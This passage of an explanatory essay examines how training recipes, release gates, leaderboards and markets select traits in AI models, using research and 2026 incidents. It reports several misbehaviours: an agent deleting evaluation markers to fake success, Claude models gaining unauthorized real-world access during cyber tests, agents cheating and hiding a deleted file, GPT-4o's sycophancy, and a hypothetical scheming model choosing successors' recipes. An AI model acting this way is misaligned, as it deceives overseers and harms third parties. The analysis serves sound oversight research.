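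Learning from scores can improve on random picking. If good recipes reliably produce aligned models and the lab runs each of the 18 passing recipes a second time, about 8 of the 9 good recipes will pass again, compared with only 1 of the 9 bad ones. This raises the chance of alignment to 90 percent and takes about 13 runs for each recipe that passes twice. The gain disappears if the same misleading feature lets a bad recipe's models pass every time.

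Finally, some tests are more useful in training than at inspection. Bayes' rule shows when:

odds that a passing model is aligned = odds before the test × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass)

Training on a test usually lowers the ratio in parentheses, but it may raise the odds of alignment before the test. In the original example, discarding failures gave a 50 percent chance of alignment. Suppose that including the test in training makes every model pass but increases the share of aligned models from 10 to 60 percent. The test can no longer help the lab identify aligned models, but a single run now gives a 60 percent chance of alignment, while the lab previously needed an average of 5.6 runs to get a model with a 50 percent chance.

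This is most plausible early in training, when a model may be too weak to fake good behavior and its values may still be easy to change. It is less plausible for a late test that a capable model can recognize. Training and testing are also less distinct than the arithmetic implies, because ordinary training data and rewards already favor some of the behavior that alignment tests measure. So neither always training on a test nor never doing so is a sound general rule. When in doubt, it seems wise to keep at least some good tests out of training, because developers who have trained on all of them have no independent way to check whether the training worked.

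### How much reused tests have misled researchers

A held-out test can lose its value even if no model trains on it. Suppose 20 recipes produce models that can each answer half of all questions of a certain kind. On a test of 400 such questions, luck typically moves a score by about 2.5 percentage points. If each model's luck is independent, the best of the 20 will score nearly 55 percent on average, and the best of 100 about 56 percent. On new questions, the winner would average 50 percent. Researchers who repeatedly pick the top scorer on the same test risk mistaking this luck for progress.

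In practice, the damage has often been smaller than researchers feared. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two collections of labeled images that researchers had used to compare models for most of a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on one collection and 11 to 14 on the other, but improvements on the old tests corresponded to even larger improvements on the new ones. If researchers had merely been fitting the old tests, the improvements on the new ones should have been smaller or absent. They attribute the drops to slightly harder images in the new sets.

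A second study by Roelofs and colleagues, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), examined more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. Contestants could check their progress against one set of data as often as the rules allowed, while a second set, used only once, determined the final ranking. The study compared results on the two sets and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

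These results are reassuring about ordinary capability tests, especially large ones, but less so about tests of motivation, because an image classifier can't notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Mallen and Shlegeris worry that developers who keep finding bad motivations will end up training on something very similar to their own evaluations. The model might then learn to behave well only in evaluations, or get better at recognizing them. They think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

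### When AI systems choose the recipes

AI systems do a growing share of this work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1 percent in March, according to Reuters. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it warrants some caution. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to check such numbers.

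An agent can also lead a piece of research without deciding which recipe survives. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents help its researchers run more experiments, but that people still judge which ideas and results to pursue and whether to scale up. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and did well on 79 percent of checks on training runs. But they failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

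According to a summary by Globaia, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speedup to AI, mainly through help to human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. These conclusions are hard for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

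Anthropic has also tested the judgment that choosing recipes requires, by comparing Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. The Next Web reports that Claude's choice was at least as good as the human's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026. Difficult moments may not be typical of research, so this doesn't mean that Claude is the better researcher. Its advantage is clearer where a computer can measure the result. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Claude made code run 52 times faster in a test where skilled people made it run four times faster.

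*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment that automated the whole loop of variation, testing and inheritance. It searched over coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the program that directs it. The system repeatedly picked an agent from an archive and had it rewrite its own program, then tested the new version and added it to the archive if it still worked. Weaker agents stayed in the archive too, since some had better descendants. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent on a set of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on a second benchmark. The language model's weights never changed, so all the improvement came from selecting and revising the code around it.

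The same project produced a clear case of cheating. The researchers wanted agents to stop falsely claiming to have used software tools, and they detected false claims by looking for special markers in the logs. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions. It could edit the code that its evaluation depended on, so the search rewarded it for disabling the test.

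Faster search also makes luck a bigger problem. On the 400-question test, the best of 10,000 equally good recipes would score nearly 60 percent, about 10 points above its true ability. Labs can reduce the error by using larger tests and checking winners on new questions. They can also prevent the agents that run the search from accessing the final tests.

Those precautions don't address the goals of an AI system that helps choose recipes. If that system were a schemer, it could favor recipes likely to give its successors the same goals, even if they started with new weights and inherited nothing from it directly. An aligned system in the same position might detect dangerous recipes that people would miss. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that very advanced AIs might eventually shape new systems deliberately and in fine detail. They concede that their model might then be of little use, because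 the new systems' motivations would depend on what the AI designers chose to build.

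## What do product teams select when they choose releases?

Product teams choose between whole packages of weights and settings, because users get all of these at once. The team picks a set of weights and writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. It also decides which tools the model can use, which actions need the user's permission, and how long the model can work before it stops or checks with the user.

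### Settings can change behavior without training

Suppose a coding agent repairs a fault correctly in 40 percent of its attempts, and a company could release it as either of two products. In one, the agent can edit code but not run it, so it makes one attempt and hands over the result. In the other, it can run the tests and try again, up to three attempts in all. Out of 100 tasks, the single-attempt product completes 40, while the other completes about 78 (40 on the first attempt, 24 on the second and about 14 on the third).

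Both products use the same weights, but only one keeps working toward the outcome after a failure, which is a mark of goal-achieving behavior. Settings can't supply an ability the model lacks. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success, three independent attempts would raise the chance only to about 3 percent. A real agent would gain less from retrying, because an agent that misunderstands a fault once will often misunderstand it again.

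Permissions work in a similar way. If a product requires approval for every command, the share of long tasks that the agent finishes without asking is zero, however capable the model is. A company that relaxes this rule can raise the share immediately.

Settings also determine how much harm a persistent agent can do. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access and ran it without the cybersecurity safeguards included in Anthropic's general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. It could not have reached them without an internet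 connection. Measuring how much the safeguards would have helped would require a matching set of runs with them turned on.

Settings are also quick to change and easy to copy. A team can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon and reuse it with the next model's weights, so settings have a kind of heredity separate from that of the weights.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the update passed review.

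OpenAI typically tests many small changes to GPT-4o's training separately, then combines the promising ones into a single candidate. For this update, the changes included fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

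Suppose, for example, that a flattering reply loses 0.3 points on the primary signal but gains 0.5 from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

- If the thumbs make up 20 percent of the total reward, flattery costs 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and gains 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so training makes it rarer.
- If they make up 40 percent, flattery costs 0.18 and gains 0.20, so training makes it more common.

Selection reverses direction at 37.5 percent. Near that point, a small change to the recipe can have a large effect on the model, and testing each ingredient alone could easily miss that effect.

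The candidate then went through OpenAI's release process. It did well on offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test that measured it. The company trusted the favorable test results over the testers' impressions and released the model.

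The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The system prompt may also have contributed to the problem. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. OpenAI's account emphasizes training. The success of the Sunday patch doesn't show that the original prompt was at fault, since a new instruction can suppress a tendency that came from training.

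The errors arose at two levels, the training recipe and the release decision. The training run reinforced replies that scored well, as it was set up to do, but the recipe's combined rewards favored flattery. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this to focusing too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. At the release level, OpenAI failed to test for sycophancy, which its own published guidelines discouraged, and then overruled the people who had noticed something wrong.

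The favorable A/B result was also weaker evidence than it seemed. Those tests measure thumbs up and thumbs down, among other things, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of feedback. A model that had learned to please users would do well on that measure whether or not it had become more useful. The testers' unease was vague, but it deserved more weight than it might seem because it didn't come from that feedback.

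OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. Under this policy, popularity would not make up for one of these problems, as it could if the team weighed all the evidence together.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. "Goals" may be too strong a word, because a broad habit of agreeing with people would explain the same behavior, and OpenAI had not designed its tests to distinguish the two.

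### The best of 27 candidates

Companies often finish development with several similarly good candidates, and they can use a public leaderboard to choose between them. Chatbot Arena was the most influential one in early 2025. Its visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model then turns the votes into scores that account for the strength of each model's opponents.

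*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions leading up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested 10, and academic labs tested none. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had its own complaints about the Arena.

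Luck inflates the winner's score, just as it does when researchers pick the top recipe on a reused test. Here, the luck lies in which visitors vote and what they ask. If the candidates are equally good, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the winner's expected lead depends on how many candidates there are:

| Candidates tested | Winner's expected lead over the true score, in standard deviations | In Arena points, if one standard deviation is 11 |
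|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |

The 11-point figure comes from an experiment in the same paper. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the Arena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are the usual 95 percent margins, one standard deviation is about 11 points, so a 17-point gap between identical models is unremarkable. But four other models ranked between the two copies.

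On the usual scale for such scores, a model with a 22-point lead over another wins about 53 percent of the votes between them. This small advantage in quality can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

Real candidates also differ in quality, so the top scorer's lead isn't only luck. Suppose true quality also varies among the 27 with a standard deviation of 11 points. The combined spread is then about 15.6 points, and the winner will score about 31 points above the average candidate. On average, half of that lead is real, so the company releases a better model than it would by choosing at random but overestimates the improvement by a factor of two.

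Singh and colleagues tried this with two versions of a larger Cohere model that had both done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. The paper also simulates the gain from private testing, but its figures conflict. One passage gives about 100 points for 10 versions, and another gives about 50 points for 20. Some of the gain would be genuine, because the simulated versions differed in true skill.

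"Better" here means more popular with Arena visitors, and companies can train for that popularity as well as select for it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefits on other tasks. Testing private versions also gives a company more visitor prompts, which it can use to train its next model.

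The paper recommends that the Arena publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. With that limit, the average bias would still be about 9 points if companies could hide the losing scores. Publishing all the scores lets readers correct for the number of attempts. Companies can protect themselves from this bias more simply by scoring the winner again on new votes.

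### How well a safety gate can detect a trait

A safety gate is a test that a candidate must pass before release. If candidates with more of some trait fail more often, the trait covaries negatively with fitness and the gate selects against it. This selection is stronger when the test result follows the trait more closely. OpenAI's gates had no test for sycophancy, so they barely selected against it, while the company's user tests probably favored it.

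Rare behavior is especially hard to catch. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has less than a 10 percent chance of revealing it. In a product that handles a million runs a day, the model would do it about 100 times a day.

Even known kinds of misbehavior can be difficult to find in existing records. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and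 found nothing else as severe. Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts would not show how often models break into systems when they have the chance, because most of those runs probably offered no opportunity to do so.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment in the company's models poses a low risk of catastrophe. It says the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, their known flaws would do little expected harm, and severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The last claim is based on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, and tests of the models themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies could change suddenly with scale. An earlier assessment, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*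 (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

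Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR changed some wording after the company's comments but did not change its conclusions.

METR had raised similar concerns earlier in the year. In March, METR (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because a model might behave differently when it recognizes a test. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence about the model's abilities, but said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

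If METR is right, these gates currently do little to separate aligned models from misaligned ones, because candidates pass by being too weak to do catastrophic harm. That reason becomes less convincing as models become more capable. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risk of losing control of AI, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to do well on alignment tests.

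A gate at public release may also come too late. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment more likely to come from a model's use inside the company than from customers' use. Staff may work with a model before its release, so Anthropic also reviews models before deploying them internally.

### Releases held back in 2026

In the best-known delay of 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos model over what it could do. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in a post for the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, write that by March Anthropic had found that Mythos could hack about as well as a national government. In April the company announced Project Glasswing, an effort to head off a cybersecurity crisis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later listed the delay among safety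 measures that had been very costly to the company.

This kind of selection is weak because a company has good reason to keep a model whose dangerous ability is also valuable. It can delay the release or add safeguards, then build the next model in much the same way, so the ability persists even though the conditions of release change.

Anthropic's response to the cybersecurity incidents suggests that known bad behavior often doesn't stop a release either. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two flaws in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both flaws in the system cards it publishes with its models, so it had detected them in some form and released the models anyway, presumably because it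 judged the flaws mild enough or the safeguards good enough.

The willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task is related to the persistence that makes agents useful, so a release gate that rejected every candidate with a trace of it might reject the most capable ones. According to Cotra, both Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they slowed their reinforcement learning after the year's incidents to improve safety. This acts on the source of the trait rather than filtering it out later. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is the clearer example of a company removing a model from use because of its behavior.

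### A written standard for the choice

A product team also needs criteria other than popularity and high scores. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, can provide these. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, reorganizes the guidance around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend. The other four are limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting human agency and acting with care.

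Suppose users slightly prefer a candidate model that praises their business plans to one that points out the flaws. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI's definition of honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is unsure of, and that human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. The critical candidate is better on both values, so a team that accepts the Spec has a reason to release that candidate despite users' preference.

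The standard affects the choice of release only if someone tests candidates against it. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but this had no effect on the GPT-4o decision because none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The new version may be harder to test against because OpenAI has removed most of its detailed style rules, many of which a simple program could presumably check, and relies more on values that require judgment. The company's reason is that more capable models will increasingly face situations that their instructions don't cover.

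In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations point the same way. Such examples would also be of little use in choosing a release, since any decent candidate would pass them. A team learns more from cases where two of the values conflict.

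OpenAI's current models do not yet fully meet the new version of the Spec, and the company is exploring new training methods to close the gap, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026). So OpenAI does not treat the Spec as a simple pass mark, but a team can still use it to compare candidates and release the one that comes closest.

The emphasis on human intent could favor more goal-achieving behavior, because a model that works out what a user is trying to accomplish, instead of following the literal request, has more reason to try another way when the obvious one fails. But *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that the new Spec also includes a principle of cooperating with people who monitor, correct or stop the model. Release tests would therefore have to distinguish working around a broken tool from working around a person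 trying to stop the model.

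## What do markets select when buyers choose among firms?

The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that markets select the firms that make a profit, whatever their reasons for acting as they did, so a firm can succeed without knowing why. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they picked at random, when only one road has gas stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an observer might credit their drivers with foresight that none of them had. Alchian also argued that other firms copy what the surviving firms seem to have done.

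In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter (1982) added an account of how successful practices persist through a firm's routines, its settled ways of hiring, setting prices and doing research. A profitable firm can invest and grow, so its routines govern a larger share of the industry, including any that contributed nothing to the profit. A firm with disappointing profits looks for new routines, often among those of its rivals.

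Autonomy could spread among AI firms even if low prices won the customers, because rivals can't easily tell which practice mattered and may copy both.

Buyers, investors and rivals act on different evidence. Buyers see the price, the speed and whether the work looks finished. Investors base their decisions on expected revenue and can fund a firm through years of losses. An acquirer may want one particular ability, as SpaceX did when it bought Cursor for its coding agent. Rivals copy whatever they can observe or learn from new employees. A practice that buyers dislike can therefore persist because investors expect it to pay off later, and rivals can copy it even if their customers never asked for it.

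### A market of twenty agents

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which nobody could plan. Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In every round, each agent had to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

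Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a 500-unit fine for each wrong answer, while in the other they paid nothing for errors but one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The researchers replaced each one by picking a survivor at random from the five most profitable and having Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation". Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts received the payment rules or the agents' results.

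A third, neutral condition had no payments. Each round, two random agents left, and rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced them. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens charged | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

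Agents started out with similar average losses in the two markets. With fines, an agent needs to be 80 percent accurate to break even, and at 37 percent it loses an average of 215 units per round. With token charges, it breaks even at 100 tokens and loses 209 units at the starting average. By the last round, the average agent in the first market earned about 70 units. The average agent in the second still lost 60, so selection had only made these agents go bankrupt more slowly.

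The neutral condition shows what rewriting does without selection. Accuracy rose there too, perhaps because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it is large enough to matter. In the Price equation, it would count as transmission. Someone who saw only the market with fines might have credited selection with the whole rise from 37 to 94 percent. Pilgrim and colleagues compared the markets' final rounds with the neutral condition's and attributed three of the four changes in the two markets to selection. The exception was the increase in tokens in the market with fines, where 443 was not significantly above the neutral 383. They also point out that the earlier cooperation experiment by Vallinder and Hughes had no such control, so biased copying might explain some of its results.

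The neutral condition probably exaggerates the rewriting bias in the market with fines, because it replaced two agents per round, while fewer than one per round went bankrupt and had to be replaced in that market. The fall in accuracy to 10 percent in the other market is a more reliable result, because any bias in the rewriting seems to have raised accuracy there.

Accuracy collapsed in that market, although it affected neither the agents' income nor their costs. Token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, and it was nearly as strong within each condition. The model does this arithmetic better when it writes out the steps, which uses more tokens. Prompts that forbade any working, such as a surviving one that began "You are a silent calculator", therefore saved money but also produced more wrong answers. Because accuracy had no direct effect on income or costs,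 it is a cleaner example of a correlated trait than hint-following was in the experiments on hitchhiking.

Selection also made the agents within each population more alike. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent in the last round descended from the same founder, out of 20. On average, 5.1 founders still had descendants when errors were fined, and 6.7 did in the neutral condition. A lineage that takes over also spreads any other peculiarities of its founder's prompt.

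Real buyers would presumably stop paying for a calculator that is wrong 90 percent of the time. The second market represents a situation where nobody checks the work, which happens in practice but rarely with arithmetic. The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and neither market priced accuracy and tokens together. The agents didn't trade or compete directly, so the setup was close to an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with money as the score. Pilgrim and colleagues chose this design to rule out strategy. As an example with strategy, they cite an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. Those agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so.

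### Training on what customers prefer

A company can adapt to its market without any firm going bankrupt. It can record which messages customers prefer and train its model to write more of them, so that customers' preferences shape the model during training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what else changes when a company does this. The title refers to a 2014 essay that uses the god Moloch as a symbol of competition that leaves everyone worse off.

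Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were trained on three tasks: writing sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o mini, playing 20 different characters, chose between them. One training method taught the model to imitate the message that most characters preferred and discarded the other. The second, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what the characters thought of the two messages. GPT-4o then checked the trained models' messages for misleading claims and other harms. The models were instructed to stay truthful throughout.

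The results for text feedback were:

| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model, in points above 50% | Harm measured | Share of messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% to 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% to 6.4% |
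| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% to 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior also increased in both models. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts was the only harm that fell. In one example of misrepresentation, the trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description never mentioned the material.

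The paper's abstract pairs results from two different training methods: a 6.3 percent increase in sales and a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The method that gained 6.3 points raised misrepresentation by 5.7 percent, from 2.28 to 2.41 percent of pitches. The sales gains are in head-to-head choices by simulated customers, not actual purchases. El and Zou checked one result with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent.

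It is also hard to tell how much of the harm came from competition. With the simpler training method, Qwen gained almost nothing in sales (0.08 points), yet its misrepresentation rose from 0.9 to 1.4 percent. Perhaps any further training on a model's own pitches makes it misrepresent facts more often. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help settle this, as the neutral condition did for Pilgrim's prompts. The best evidence for a link with the audience's preferences is Qwen on social media, where the largest gain came with nearly three times as much disinformation.

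### When all the copies share one fate

A company may sell thousands of copies of the same model, and one event can affect them all. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study this case mathematically in *Alignment by Socialization*. Each copy of an agent chooses between finishing its task and following a rule that conflicts with it. In every round, the environment rewards one of these actions, the same one for all copies. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves m copies, and the rest leave none.

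Suppose that the environment rewards finishing the task in 80 percent of rounds. An individual copy does best by always finishing the task, but if every copy does so, the whole line dies out in the first round that rewards the rule. When a share f of the copies finishes the task, the line's size multiplies by mf in 80 percent of rounds and by m(1 − f) in the others. Because these factors multiply over time, the average of their logarithms gives the long-run growth rate:

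growth rate = 0.8 log(mf) + 0.2 log(m(1 − f))

Typical growth is highest when 0.8/f = 0.2/(1 − f), where f is the share of copies sent to the task, so f = 0.8. If m is 2, a line that sends 80 percent of its copies to the task typically grows 21 percent per round. A line that sends 95 percent grows about 5 percent, and one that splits its copies evenly stays the same size. A copy in the fastest-growing line succeeds 68 percent of the time, less often than a copy that always finishes the task.

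This result depends on the shared risk. If each copy faces its own independent outcome, always finishing the task is also best for the line. If all copies share the same outcome in half of the rounds, the best share for finishing the task is 88 percent. Most purchases look like the independent case, since each customer judges the work they received. A ban, or a scandal that drives customers away from every copy at once, looks like the shared case. Ordinary sales would therefore push toward finishing the task, and a line of agents would gain from following the less often rewarded rule only under the threat of a shared loss.

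Brennan and colleagues also compare ways of determining the agent's choices. An agent that balances the task against the rule with fixed weights will break the rule if the task is valuable enough, however much weight the rule has and even if people never reward breaking it. In a market, customers with urgent and lucrative work would probably discover this first.

An agent that learns from experience avoids this problem, because it tracks how often each action was rewarded and ignores how much the task is worth. But later training can undo what it learned. If an agent was rewarded for following the rule in all of its first 100 encounters with a situation, and is then rewarded only for finishing the task, it takes another 100 encounters before it breaks the rule at least half the time. It is more likely than not to break the rule at least once within the first 12 of these. If it was rewarded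 for following the rule 1,000 times, these numbers become 1,000 and 37. An agent that gives a tenth of the weight to its latest experience breaks the rule at least half the time after at most seven encounters, no matter how long it followed the rule before.

A firm could forbid the action outright, and the agent would never violate the rule. But if the environment rewards the forbidden action 5 percent of the time, the rule lasts an average of 20 encounters.

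The learner in this model is a simple counter, and real training can behave differently. When Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks to repeat whichever actions had earned rewards, the networks drifted toward always taking the action that was rewarded more often. The only network that came close to the right mixture was trained instead to predict which action the environment would reward, and it kept training on its whole history. Another assumption of the model is that the environment rewards good conduct at least some of the time, and whether buyers do so is an empirical question.

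### What buyers can see

What customers value is hard to infer from sales. Many subscriptions cover both chat and agents, so revenue alone doesn't show which one a customer is paying for. Customers may also put up with an agent that never asks questions because it is cheaper or writes better code.

Buyers could select against cheating, because products differ widely in how often they do it. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with rates for 20 models averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted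 a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

The number of runs is small, so small differences between scores mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with an error range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Uncertainty of that size could not explain the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent.

A company's name is an unreliable guide to the trait. Gray Swan found cheating in 8.0 percent of runs with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6 percent with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both far below the rate for the older Flash model. The order of the companies also changes with the test, so a buyer who wants a safe model has to decide which danger matters most. Another of the tracker's tests measures whether attackers can take over an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026)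 reports that two Gemini 4 models did best on this test, with a chance of about 2.4 percent that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed. For Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the chance was 94.3 percent.

Without such tests, cheating is difficult for a buyer to notice and can look like competence. For example, suppose one coding agent solves 60 out of 100 tasks, fakes 1 and openly fails at 39, while another solves 65, fakes 30 and openly fails at 5. A customer who only checks whether the automated tests pass sees 61 successes from the first and 95 from the second. If the customer later discovers the fakes, the comparison depends on how much each fake costs. If a real solution is worth 1, an open failure is worth 0 and a fake costs c, the first agent is worth 60 − c and the second 65 − 30c. The first is the better purchase whenever a fake costs more than about 17 percent of what a real solution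 is worth.

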